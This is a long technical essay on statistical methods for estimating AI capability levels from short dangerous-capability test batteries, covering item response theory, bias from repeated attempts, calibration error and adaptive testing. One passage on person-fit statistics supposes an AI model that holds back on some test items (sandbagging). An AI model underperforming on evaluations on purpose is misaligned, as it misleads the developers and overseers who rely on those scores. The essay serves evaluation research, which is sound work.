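The corrections by Lord and Warm do not apply here because they rely on a likelihood with a smooth peak, and this one drops abruptly at its peak. If the rate is constant, a simple correction is to add 1/k to the highest level passed. For a model at level 5 with k = 0.5, this changes the bias from −1.84 to +0.16 and lowers the root mean squared error from 2.39 to 1.54. But k is hard to know. A tester who believes k is 2 when it is 0.5 would add only half a level and leave a bias of −1.34.

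The bias can also be corrected without knowing k. The problem is like estimating how many raffle tickets someone sold from the few numbers you have seen. The highest number seen is too low on average, and the gap is likely to be bigger the fewer tickets you have seen. If the pass rate is constant and a model passes at least one test, multiplying the highest level passed by (m + 1)/m, where m is the number of passes, removes the bias exactly. A model with three passes, the highest at level 6, would get an estimate of 8. I doubt testers should use this correction as it stands, because it assumes that a model is as likely to pass a test just below its limit as a very easy one.

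### What chance passes do to the rule

The assumption of no false passes is less extreme than it sounds. If a model's level means the hardest task it could ever do, then any genuine pass proves that its level is at least as high as that of the task it passed. Good scoring also rules out blind guessing. Irregular, for instance, counts a run as successful only when a random string hidden in the target system appears in the model's commands or output.

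Under the Rasch model, however, an AI model will sometimes pass items well above its latent ability, so latent ability is not an upper limit of this kind. The highest-level-passed rule gives the AI model full credit for each such pass.

Suppose a test has seven items, at difficulties −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an AI model taking it has a true ability of 0. Under the Rasch model, the AI model passes the items at difficulties 3, 2 and 1 in 5, 12 and 27 percent of runs, respectively. A run with no passes scores −4. The figures in the rest of this example are exact sums over all possible results unless marked as approximate, and they do not come from a published study.

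The highest-level-passed rule has a bias of +0.20 logits and a root mean squared error of 1.31. Maximum likelihood, with estimates capped at ±4, has no bias here because the battery is symmetrical around the model's ability, and its root mean squared error is 1.07. The rule's bias is fairly small because lucky passes raise the estimate by nearly as much as failures on items near the model's ability lower it.

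How the rule compares with maximum likelihood depends on the model's ability. For a model at −2, the rule overstates ability by 0.31 logits, and its root mean squared error is 1.44, against 1.08 for maximum likelihood. For a model at +2, it understates ability by 0.21 logits, but its root mean squared error is slightly lower, at 1.00 against 1.08, because the battery has no items above +3 that could push the estimate far too high. The same ceiling makes the rule greatly understate the ability of stronger models. A model with a true ability of +5 would get an average estimate of +2.88.

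On a single test, the two estimates can differ much more than these averages do. If a model passes only the hardest item and fails the six easier ones, the rule gives +3 and maximum likelihood gives −2.94. Under the Rasch model, a model with an ability of 0 would produce this result about once in 43,000 tests. A tester who sees it should probably question the item's difficulty rating before trusting either estimate.

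The rule is especially sensitive to wrong difficulty ratings, because its estimate comes from a single item. Suppose the item rated +3 really has a difficulty of 0, so that our model passes it half the time. The rule's bias then rises from +0.20 to +1.53. The bias of maximum likelihood rises only to +0.50, because it also uses the other six items. An item that is harder than its rating distorts the rule's estimate less, since the model just fails that item more often. Errors in the ratings therefore tend to push the highest level passed upwards.

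Adding tests also has opposite effects in the two models. Without false passes, more tests narrow the gap between the highest pass and the true level, so the estimate improves. Under the Rasch model, more tests mean more chances for a lucky pass. With five items at each of the seven difficulties instead of one, the rule's bias would be +1.71, while the large-sample standard error of maximum likelihood would fall from 1.03 to 0.46. A developer who adds tests but keeps the rule could therefore get a worse estimate of θ.

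### One success in five attempts

Evaluators often run a model several times on each item and count the item as passed if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, this affects the rule in the same way as adding items. The table uses the seven items above and a model with a true ability of 0.

| How the tester counts an item as passed | Bias of the highest-level-passed rule | Root mean squared error |
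|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds out of one | +0.20 | 1.31 |
| Any of five attempts succeeds | +1.71 | 1.94 |
| At least three of five succeed | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| All five succeed | −2.17 | 2.37 |

The average estimate for the same model differs by almost four logits between the "any" and "all" rules. Requiring three successes keeps the bias small, but maximum likelihood applied to all 35 attempts would do better, with a root mean squared error of about 0.5.

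It is debatable whether "any of five" is biased, because it could be seen as measuring a different ability, namely what the model can do in five tries. To have an even chance of at least one success in five, a model needs a 12.9 percent chance on each attempt. A model with θ = 0 has that chance on an item of difficulty 1.91, so its five-attempt ability is +1.91. The rule's average estimate of +1.71 is slightly below that.

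I think the reply is right, but only if the capability threshold refers to the same number of attempts. Ten attempts would raise the target to 2.6 logits and a hundred to 5.0, so a threshold that doesn't specify the number has no fixed meaning. Gekker and colleagues list several forms a threshold may take, such as a test score, a number of software flaws found from a given list, or performance at high-school level, but none of these specifies how many attempts the model gets. This is an instance of Jo and Wilson's broader complaint that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means.

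The appropriate number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone searching for a flaw in software they have downloaded can run a model hundreds of times and needs only one success. An intruder in a company's network may get only one try, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. If a developer compares an any-of-five score with a threshold that experts set with single attempts in mind, the error of +1.71 is in practice a bias, though it errs towards caution.

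These calculations assume that repeated attempts on an item are independent. If a model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, further attempts change nothing and the inflation disappears. In real results, the share of tasks solved at least once can be much higher than the average success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 long hacking scenarios (64 percent) at least once, while its average success rate across attempts was 28 percent. It also solved all 22 shorter challenges at least once, although its average success rate on those about evading detection was 56 percent.

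Counting a challenge as solved after a single success can even reverse a ranking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model solved 20 of the 22 shorter challenges at least once. That is slightly fewer than the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but Astra's average success rate was higher in two of the three categories and practically equal in the third. The comparison is loose because the two counts come from separate reports and the number of attempts may have differed.

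### Reading a level off a success curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a 2025 blog post, proposes a rule that uses more of the data than scoring by the highest level passed. The tester groups challenges by difficulty, calculates the share of successful attempts at each level, and plots these shares as a curve, which should fall as difficulty rises. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset success rate. The post gives 10 percent as an example of this rate.

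The difficulty levels depend on human judgement. Irregular sorts its cyber challenges into five levels, from Strawman, which only checks that a model can follow simple instructions, to Expert, which should challenge top professionals. It sets the boundaries using a scoring system that its *Introducing SOLVE* describes as a framework for making a judgement, not an objective score.

Under the Rasch model, the 10 percent point lies 2.20 logits above θ, whatever the AI model's ability. This offset is harmless if the threshold uses the same definition. The rule also has an advantage over counting any success, because extra attempts make the curve more accurate but leave the expected success rate unchanged.

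This advantage disappears when there are few attempts. With fewer than ten attempts at a level, a single success puts the observed rate above 10 percent, so the rule becomes the highest-level-passed rule with any success counting as a pass. With nine attempts, a model whose true success rate is 2 percent would reach the 10 percent threshold in 17 percent of tests, and a model whose true rate is 20 percent would miss it in 13 percent of tests, by failing all nine attempts. With fifty independent attempts, these errors would drop to 0.3 and 2 percent. Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times, but the post doesn't estimate the rule's error or set a minimum number of attempts, and no published study appears to have done so either.

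Irregular has published success rates by difficulty for two models on FrontierCyber, a much larger set of 226 challenges. It predicted the difficulty of each challenge in advance and did not convert the results into a capability level.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The 10 percent rule places both models between Hard and Elite. If the tester draws straight lines between the points, GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate crosses 10 percent about two fifths of the way from Hard to Elite, and GPT-6 Astra's about three quarters of the way. The models are about a third of a level apart, although GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. With a preset rate of 20 percent, GPT-6 Astra would still be between Hard and Elite, but GPT-5.6 Sol would not reach Easy. The choice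 of preset rate therefore probably matters more here than sampling error.

Neither response model fits this table well. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate is roughly flat up to Hard and zero above it, which resembles the no-false-pass model with a constant detection rate. But in that model the detection rate is a property of the tests, so two AI models with the same highest level should have similar success rates below it, and GPT-6 Astra's rate on Easy challenges is more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Rasch model allows for such a difference, but it predicts that success falls steadily with difficulty, and both AI models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The predicted difficulties may be wrong for many challenges. Irregular warns that they can be, and that a single success or failure may reflect luck, so it judges capability from the whole set.

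The zeros at Elite determine where both curves cross 10 percent. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of Elite challenges, which Irregular does not give. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all of them about 35 percent of the time if there were ten, and about 4 percent of the time if there were thirty.

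## Simulation studies with a known true ability

The true ability of a real AI model is unknown, so testers can't directly measure the bias in an estimate of it. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true ability and the properties of the items, and a computer draws passes and fails from a response formula. The experimenter then estimates the ability from those results alone. The average error over thousands of repetitions is the bias. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), which compares two ways of ranking AI models, relies on simulation because only synthetic data come with a known true ranking.

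Statisticians call a simulation based on random draws a Monte Carlo study. Its precision depends on the number of repetitions. If single estimates have a standard deviation of one logit, the average of 100,000 of them is accurate to about 0.003 logits. With 100 repetitions, the average would be off by about 0.1 logits, which is as large as many of the biases being studied.

### Tests with known item difficulties

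Warm (1985) compared the weighted likelihood estimate with maximum likelihood and the Bayesian posterior mode in two Monte Carlo studies. The studies covered conventional tests, in which everyone gets the same items, and tailored tests, in which the next item depends on the answers so far. The weighted estimate did better than both alternatives on several criteria over a wide range of abilities. *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory* treats the item parameters as known constants in this comparison.

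Tailored tests are an easy case for maximum likelihood because they keep the items close to the test-taker's ability, where Lord's formula puts the bias near zero. In a fixed battery of very hard tasks, the items are far above the ability of all but the strongest models, where the bias is larger.

In a later exact calculation for 25 items, Linacre found a bias below 0.1 logits for anyone within 2 logits of the test's centre. *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction* also covers items with partial credit. In a test of 12 items with four possible scores each, Warm's correction again worked, and the bias of maximum likelihood was again too small to matter for most practical purposes. But such a test has 36 points to earn, so it is much more informative than 12 pass/fail items. Anthropic's September version of the DNA screening test had five grading criteria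 per pathogen, and counting only full passes discards any information from designs that met three or four of them.

### Five items and twelve

Sinharay simulated how four estimators behave as a test gets longer. The five simulated examinees had true abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The shortest test had 12 items under the two-parameter model, with difficulties drawn from a standard normal distribution and discriminations mostly between 0.7 and 1.5. The longer tests repeated these items to reach lengths of 60, 240 and 1,200. Each examinee took each test 100,000 times. Sinharay capped the maximum likelihood estimates at ±4 and used a standard normal prior for the two Bayesian estimates, the posterior mode and the posterior mean.

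On the shorter tests, the average estimates were often visibly wrong. They approached the true values as the tests got longer, but the Bayesian estimates did so much more slowly than the maximum likelihood and weighted likelihood estimates, especially for examinees far from the prior's mean of 0. With enough items, even the Bayesian averages for examinees with true abilities of −2 and 2 were essentially correct.

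Sinharay presents these averages as graphs, so the table below uses the same cap and prior to give numbers for simpler tests, in which every item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The second row again uses Linacre's convention for zero and perfect scores. The numbers are exact sums over all possible scores and do not come from a published study. Each cell gives the bias, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

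| Estimator | 5 items, θ = −2 | 5 items, θ = −1 | 12 items, θ = −2 | 12 items, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, capped at ±4 | −0.65 (1.61) | −0.41 (1.54) | −0.30 (1.07) | −0.13 (0.81) |
| Maximum likelihood, Linacre's convention | +0.01 (0.88) | −0.15 (1.06) | −0.23 (0.94) | −0.13 (0.79) |
| Weighted likelihood | +0.31 (0.85) | +0.04 (0.91) | +0.05 (0.79) | 0.00 (0.67) |
| Posterior mode | +1.11 (1.17) | +0.47 (0.66) | +0.73 (0.81) | +0.26 (0.50) |

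Linacre's conclusion that the bias is negligible doesn't hold for tests this short. With five items, the capped estimate is 0.65 logits too low for a model at −2, because that model fails every item in 53 percent of tests and each of those results is scored as −4. Linacre's convention removes nearly all the bias in that case, but only by luck, since the same convention leaves a bias of −0.23 with 12 items.

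On five items, weighted likelihood has a much smaller root mean squared error than capped maximum likelihood, mostly because it gives zero scores a less extreme value. Removing bias, which it was designed to do, contributes little. For the model at −2, removing all the bias from capped maximum likelihood would lower its error only from 1.61 to 1.47. Switching to Linacre's convention, which also makes zero scores less extreme, lowers it to 0.88, close to the 0.85 of weighted likelihood. Weighted likelihood is still biased by +0.31 here, which fits Linacre's finding that the correction works from about seven items upwards.

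At −1, the posterior mode has the largest bias of the estimators but the smallest root mean squared error. A prior helps when the model's ability is close to the prior's centre and hurts when it is far away. The results for strong models mirror those for weak ones, so the mode would understate a model at +2 by 1.11 logits on five items, 0.73 on twelve and still about 0.2 on 60. A developer who wants low average error across ordinary models could reasonably choose the posterior mode, but it is a poor choice for spotting an unusually capable one.

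Choi compares estimators on real answers to a five-item test, the LSAT data, where a perfect score stood for 67, 75 or 100 percent of mastery depending on the estimator. The examinees' true mastery is unknown, so the comparison shows how far the estimators disagree but not which of them is biased. Choi's simulations instead test whether a scale from 0 to 1 measures better than the usual unbounded one. Three attempts found no advantage, and the small differences went in both directions. This is unsurprising for perfect scores, because no model can separate test-takers whose answers are identical, so a convention or a prior has to decide how far above the hardest item to place them.

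Choi also tried using a learner's past results as the prior for the next test. Simply carrying the old estimate forward did worse than ignoring those results. A developer who centres the prior for a new AI model on its predecessor's ability takes a similar risk if ability has jumped between the two releases.

### One item per test-taker

One item per test-taker can be enough to measure a group's ability. Suppose 1,000 test-takers each have a 10 percent chance of passing and each attempts one item of difficulty 0. The pooled pass rate will be close to 10 percent, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. In logits, the estimate of the group's ability is about −2.20, with a standard error of 0.11.

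The same answers are almost useless for estimating any one member's ability. Maximum likelihood gives plus or minus infinity, and weighted likelihood can only give +1.10 or −1.10. The average of the 1,000 weighted estimates would be about −0.88, which is 1.32 logits above the group's true ability, and adding test-takers would not reduce that error. To estimate the group's ability, the tester has to pool the answers first and then convert the pooled rate to logits.

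A developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs an ability estimate for that model. Results from a hundred other models could show how capable models generally are, but the newest model is often the most likely to differ from the others.

### Difficulties that testers have to estimate

All the calculations above give the estimator the true item difficulties. In practice, testers often estimate the difficulties from the results of earlier test-takers, known as the calibration sample, and then treat those estimates as exact. If N earlier models of known ability each have a chance P of passing an item, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is roughly

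1/√(N × P(1 − P))

With P = ½, this is 0.06 logits for a thousand models and 0.89 for five. On a battery of ten such items calibrated on five models, the errors partly cancel, and the average difficulty is typically off by 0.28 logits. Like any error shared by all the difficulties, this biases the estimates of later models, and nobody can predict the direction.

Cheng and Yuan propose an upward correction to the standard error of the maximum likelihood ability estimate. The usual formula includes only random error from the test itself, and their correction adds the error from calibration. In the ten-item example, the correction raises the standard error from 0.63 to 0.69 logits for a model with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly.

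The approximation makes small calibration samples look more accurate than they are. If five earlier models each have a 50 percent chance of passing an item, they will all pass or all fail it 6 percent of the time, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the item's difficulty is then infinite. With ten such items, there is a 48 percent chance that this happens to at least one. Dangerous-capability tasks tend to be harder than that. If each model has only a 10 percent chance of passing, all five will fail a given item 59 percent of the time, and the tester will learn only that the item is hard.

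Errors in individual difficulty ratings also create a bias that more items do not remove. Suppose a tester rates every item at difficulty 0, but half of them really have difficulty −1 and half +1. A model with a true ability of −2 will pass 27 percent of the easier items and 5 percent of the harder ones, or 15.8 percent overall. The Rasch formula with all difficulties at 0 converts this rate to −1.67, which is 0.33 logits too high. By symmetry, it would give a model with a true ability of +2 an estimate of only +1.67. The estimates are wrong even though the rating errors average zero, because the pass rate for the mixed items changes more gradually with ability than the formula assumes.

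The standard corrections rely on the same item parameters. In *Bias Correction for the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of Ability*, Zhang (2005) simulated tests with estimated parameters to see how much bias Lord's and Warm's methods still remove. Under the three-parameter model, which includes a floor for guessing, both may remove less bias than they do with the true parameters. The floor is probably part of the reason, since how often people guess an item correctly can be estimated only from test-takers too weak to solve it. Open-ended tasks with almost no chance of a lucky pass avoid this problem.

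Researchers later looked for remedies. Zhang and Lu (2007), in *Refinement of a Bias-Correction Procedure for the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, warn that conclusions drawn from ability estimates can mislead if the tester ignores uncertainty in the item parameters. Lee and Zhang (2008), in *Comparing Different Approaches of Bias Correction for Ability Estimation in IRT Models*, compare several approaches, including a corrected version of the weighted likelihood estimate. Another approach, the expected response function, averages the chance of passing over the plausible values of an item's parameters. In the example above, a tester who knew that each item was equally likely to have difficulty −1 or +1 could use the averaged curve to correctly estimate an ability of −2 from a pass rate of 15.8 percent.

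Estimating abilities and difficulties together by maximum likelihood biases the difficulty estimates, however many test-takers there are, because each additional test-taker adds another unknown ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of a large multiple-choice benchmark, avoids the method for this reason. For example, suppose a Rasch test has two items, and item A is easier than item B by d logits. Models that pass both or neither provide no information about d. Among those that pass exactly one, the odds that it was A are e^d. The joint method places all of these models midway between the two items, where a gap of d would give odds of only e^(d/2) of passing A, so it doubles the gap to match the observed odds. With n items, the method exaggerates the gaps by a factor of roughly n/(n − 1), which is about 11 percent for a battery of ten.

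### Few models and clusters of models

Makers of school tests calibrate items on hundreds or thousands of students, whose abilities often roughly follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks usually have far more items and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may be skewed or clustered. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how these differences affect the estimates. It simulated results under three common response models, in 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks.

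The study compared four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters and is slow. Variational inference uses a faster approximation instead, and the fourth tool is a neural network. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed.

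Clustered abilities make estimates of item difficulty less precise, partly because a response gives the most information about an item's difficulty when the test-taker's ability is close to that difficulty. For example, suppose half the models have an ability of −2 and half +2. Each model then gives 0.105 units of information about an item of difficulty 0, compared with 0.25 from a model of ability 0. The tester would need about 2.4 times as many models to get the same precision as from models at 0.

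A calibration sample can also contain fewer distinct models than its size suggests. The sample in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* has 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard, but only 869 distinct sets of model weights and 50 combinations of model family and size. Item difficulties estimated from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.992 across the 14,042 items. The paper concludes that the redundancy does not harm the item parameters.

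That seems right for ranking the items within this population, but a correlation would not reveal an error that the two halves share. Both halves probably contain close relatives of the same models, and a correlation doesn't change if all the difficulties in one half shift by the same amount. If variants of one model behaved almost identically, the effective sample would be closer to 50 than to 1,000, and the standard error for an item of medium difficulty would be about 0.28 logits instead of 0.06. Different items might also be hard for a new model trained in a different way.

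Simulations designed for language models tend to be large compared with a dangerous-capability battery. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* varies the number of models from 25 to 1,000 with 100 items, and the number of items from 25 to 1,000 with 100 models. A developer with ten tasks and results from five earlier models is well below both ranges. A sensible precaution would be to simulate the actual battery, including the calibration step, and to repeat the simulation with task difficulties that are higher, lower or more spread out than the tester believes.

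### Whether AI models follow the formula

The experimenter sets a simulated model's true ability, θ. Jo and Wilson emphasise that ability in an item response model is a parameter of an assumed process that generates the answers. If a real AI model's passes and fails do not come from such a process, there is no single true θ to compare an estimate with, and a bias calculated in a simulation has no direct counterpart for that model.

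The process chosen to generate the data can also favour one method. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* generates its data from the two-parameter item response model, then compares that model's rankings with rankings by simple averages, so any advantage the model shows is on data that fit its assumptions. In one set-up, 12 language models each take the same eight tasks from GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark, with true abilities derived from published leaderboard scores. Using published scores makes the size of the abilities plausible, but it isn't evidence that the response formula is right.

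The assumption that tasks are independent matters a great deal for a short battery. Suppose a battery has ten tasks in five pairs, and the tasks in each pair depend on the same skill, so a model always passes or fails both. If the model has a 10 percent chance of passing each task, a simulation that treats the tasks as independent would put its chance of passing none at 35 percent. The real chance would be 59 percent, the same as for five independent tasks. The simulation would then understate all the errors for the ten-task battery, and running more repetitions would not reveal the mistake.

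Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to check one test-taker's answers against the formula. These statistics measure how surprising a pattern of passes and fails is, given the estimated ability. In principle, they could flag an AI model that fails easy items and passes hard ones, perhaps because it memorised some answers or held back on others. In a paper mainly about how to standardise such statistics, Sinharay simulated how often they raise a false alarm when every test-taker follows the formula. With 12 items and a nominal rate of 1 percent, a common version used with maximum likelihood flagged 1.7 percent of patterns, and a version with a corrected mean, used with weighted likelihood, flagged 1.2 percent.

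A short battery gives these statistics little data. If all the items are equally hard, every pattern with the same number of passes is equally probable under the Rasch model. The most common of these statistics then has a numerator of zero at the maximum likelihood estimate, whichever items the model passed. It can detect an odd pattern only if the difficulties differ, and then it is only as accurate as the difficulty ratings. When a model passes a hard task and fails an easy one, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the model is unusual or the ratings are wrong.

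## Studies of recorded answers from language models

Hundreds of language models have answered the same long benchmarks, and researchers can reuse those answers to study short tests. They estimate a model's ability from its answers to a small subset of the items, then compare this estimate with the one from the full benchmark to see how much accuracy the shorter test loses. Because the answers come from real models, researchers don't have to assume that a response formula generated them.

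The main limit of this design is that the full-benchmark estimate stands in for a truth that nobody knows. Such a study can observe only

θ̂_short − θ̂_full = (θ̂_short − θ) − (θ̂_full − θ)

and any error that both estimates share cancels out. If weak scaffolding lowers a model's estimate by one logit on the subset and by one logit on the full benchmark, the two agree perfectly and both are wrong. The design can therefore detect errors that come from having few items, but not errors from items that measure the wrong thing or from ability that the test failed to draw out. Most of the published figures also give only the size of the difference and not its direction, so they mix bias with scatter.

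### Short forms of eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted two-parameter models to answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and one tests whether it answers truthfully. They do not measure dangerous capability. A model that refuses more gets a higher "ability" estimate even if it knows just as much about weapons as a model that refuses less. But the statistical problem of estimating a latent quantity from few items is the same, and few other studies of safety tests have answers from so many models.

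The researchers split the models at random 20 times. Each time, they used three quarters of the models to estimate the item parameters and choose the items, and the rest to test the short forms. They built one 25-item form for each of three factors they found in the data, and compared each form with random sets of the same size.

| 25-item form | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
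|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The errors are root mean squared errors in predicting the full score, which runs from 0 to 1. They are small for 25 items. For a model that passes half the items, the share passed on 25 random items has a standard error of 0.10, and even the random forms have smaller errors than that. One reason may be that many models score well away from one half, where sampling error is smaller. Another is probably the last step of the method, a regression that converts each short result into a predicted full score. The regression is fitted to the calibration models, so it pulls predictions towards their typical full scores, much as a prior would.

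Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the sign of one of the eight benchmarks before averaging helped more than any method they tried for selecting items. On that benchmark, models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and strict models tend to do badly. Reversing its sign raised the rank correlation between 25 random items and the average of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82.

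### Discriminations that shrink on a second look

A tester needs to know items' discriminations to choose informative ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable these discriminations are by fitting the two-parameter model separately to two halves of their sample. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items retained 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, both benchmarks of harmful requests.

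The cause is the same as when a developer reports the best of several snapshots. The items that appear to discriminate best do so partly by chance. An item that happens to divide a small sample perfectly into passes and fails has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits better. Retention rose to 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench after regularisation, which here means adding prior distributions that make extreme item parameters less plausible.

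Overstated discriminations bias the ability estimate. For n equally hard items with the same discrimination a, the maximum likelihood estimate is

θ̂ = b + ln(K/(n − K))/a

so if a is too large, the estimate is too close to the items' difficulty. Suppose the second half of the sample gives the right values. On a long test made up of such items, a model two logits above their difficulty would come out only 0.56 logits above it with the unregularised AdvBench values, and 1.36 with the regularised ones. The standard error would shrink by the same factor, so the wrong estimate would also look precise. These are calculations from the retention figures, and the paper does not report this effect on ability.

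Each half of that sample had almost a hundred models. A developer with results from only five earlier models is unlikely to be able to estimate discriminations, and could instead use the Rasch model, which assumes they are equal. The Rasch model does not fit the recorded answers well. Discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and a standard significance test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But the Rasch model did better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. With only a handful of models, assuming equal discriminations probably causes less error than estimating them.

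In the same comparison, adding a guessing floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, HarmBench, and by only one of two criteria. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that HarmBench's AI grader is lenient on some items, which would give even the weakest models some chance of passing. An unreliable grader of exploits or virus designs could have the same effect, even though a model can hardly pass such open-ended tasks by guessing.

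### Choosing items during the test

A fixed short form gives every model the same items. The alternative is an adaptive test, another name for the tailored tests that Warm simulated. After every answer, the software updates the ability estimate and calculates how much information each unused item would give at that ability. Under the two-parameter model this is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

which is largest for sharp items that the model has an even chance of passing. A model that passes gets a harder item next, and a model that fails gets an easier one.

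*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared adaptive with random item selection on eight benchmarks. On three of them, about ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 21 percent. With 50, random items did as well as adaptive ones or better on five of the eight. Adaptive selection therefore helps most when tests are very short, which seems encouraging for dangerous-capability batteries.

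But an adaptive test needs a large stock of calibrated items. The ten items cut the cost of testing a new model by 97 to 99 percent only because more than a hundred other models had already answered every item. A developer with only ten biology tasks has no larger stock to select from. It could give a model the hard tasks first and stop early, but that would only save money, not make the estimate more accurate.

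In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used far more data, drawing on public leaderboard results for more than 3,000 models on five general benchmarks. They calibrated the items on 90 percent of the models under the three-parameter model, which includes a guessing floor, and tested their method, ATLAS, on the rest. A test ends when the standard error falls to a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. Every test on these benchmarks is therefore at least three times as long as a ten-item battery.

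The results vary considerably by benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions and had a mean absolute error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The models' abilities ranged from about −3 to 3 on this scale. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 70 adaptively chosen questions gave the same error as 100 random ones, 0.150.

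A badly chosen fixed form can produce much larger errors than a random one. MetaBench, an earlier project, selected short subsets of the same benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that its 58-question HellaSwag subset had a mean absolute error of 1.57. Their plots show large downward deviations, so much of this error is bias that understates ability. They attribute the error to poor coverage by the chosen items. Nobody would discover such an error in a dangerous-capability battery, because it has no 5,600-item version for comparison.

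### Weighted likelihood and Bayesian references

The full-benchmark estimate also depends on the formula used to calculate it. During the test, ATLAS uses the Bayesian posterior mean. Li and colleagues mainly used weighted likelihood for the reference estimate based on all the questions, then repeated the comparison using a posterior mean for the reference as well. The table gives the mean absolute errors when the test stopped at a standard error of 0.1.

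| Benchmark | Average questions | Error against weighted likelihood | Error against posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.136 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.087 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

The choice of reference hardly matters on four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, changing the reference nearly halves the error even though the adaptive tests are the same, so the two references must differ by at least 0.07 on average. This is odd because estimators should nearly agree after 5,600 questions, as they did in Sinharay's long simulated tests. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is a group of very weak models close to the guessing floor, where even thousands of questions provide little information.

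Results were better behaved on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark that Li and colleagues tested subject by subject. College chemistry has only 77 usable questions, and at the strictest setting every model answered all of them. The adaptive estimate and the reference therefore used identical answers, so the average difference of 0.029 between them comes entirely from the formulas. It is tiny, but it would grow on a shorter test, where the prior carries more weight.

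The table also suggests that some of the reported standard errors are too small. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean absolute value would be about 0.08. TruthfulQA and ARC are close to that, but WinoGrande and GSM8K are well above it with either reference. Some tests may have reached the 500-question limit before they were precise enough, and the standard error formula ignores uncertainty in the item parameters. A tester who relied on such a standard error would be overconfident even with thousands of calibration models.

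### A large bank of hazardous knowledge

*FUSE* is the closest match to dangerous-capability testing among these studies. Its framework covers hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and the harmfulness of a model's answers. For the knowledge part, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve commercial models 3,773 four-option questions on biology and chemistry. They estimated each model's ability by maximum likelihood under a Rasch model with a guessing floor of 0.25.

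They set the difficulty of each item from p, the share of the twelve models that passed it:

b = ln((1 − p)/(p − 0.25))

This is the difficulty that would produce the share p if all twelve models had an ability of zero. It has no finite value if every model passes or if p is 0.25 or less, so Jin and colleagues replace such shares with 0.999 and 0.251. With twelve models, only ten different difficulties are possible. Some of them, calculated from the formula, are:

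| Models that passed the item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| 12 | −6.62 |
| 11 | −2.08 |
| 9 | −0.69 |
| 6 | +0.69 |
| 4 | +2.08 |
| 3 or fewer | +6.62 |

An item's difficulty rises by 4.5 logits when the number of models that pass it falls from four to three. The value of 6.62 depends on the choice of 0.251, and would have been 4.30 with 0.26. An item that three models passed also gets the same difficulty as one that no model passed. These items should separate the most able models, so the top of the scale depends partly on a convention, much as a capped ability estimate does.

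The formula also makes the difficulties look closer together than they are, because it ignores differences between the models. If half the models had an ability of −2 and half +2, an item of difficulty 2 would get a rating of only 1.05. The abilities in FUSE are at least that spread out. In chemistry they range from −4.09 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to +1.21 for GPT-5.5.

The reported standard errors are small, between 0.09 and 0.16 logits, but they are calculated as if the difficulties were exact. Jin and colleagues estimate that having only twelve models typically adds another 0.03 to 0.04 logits of scatter, and 0.19 for items at the lower limit. They also recalibrated the bank repeatedly, leaving out one model each time, and the ranking barely changed.

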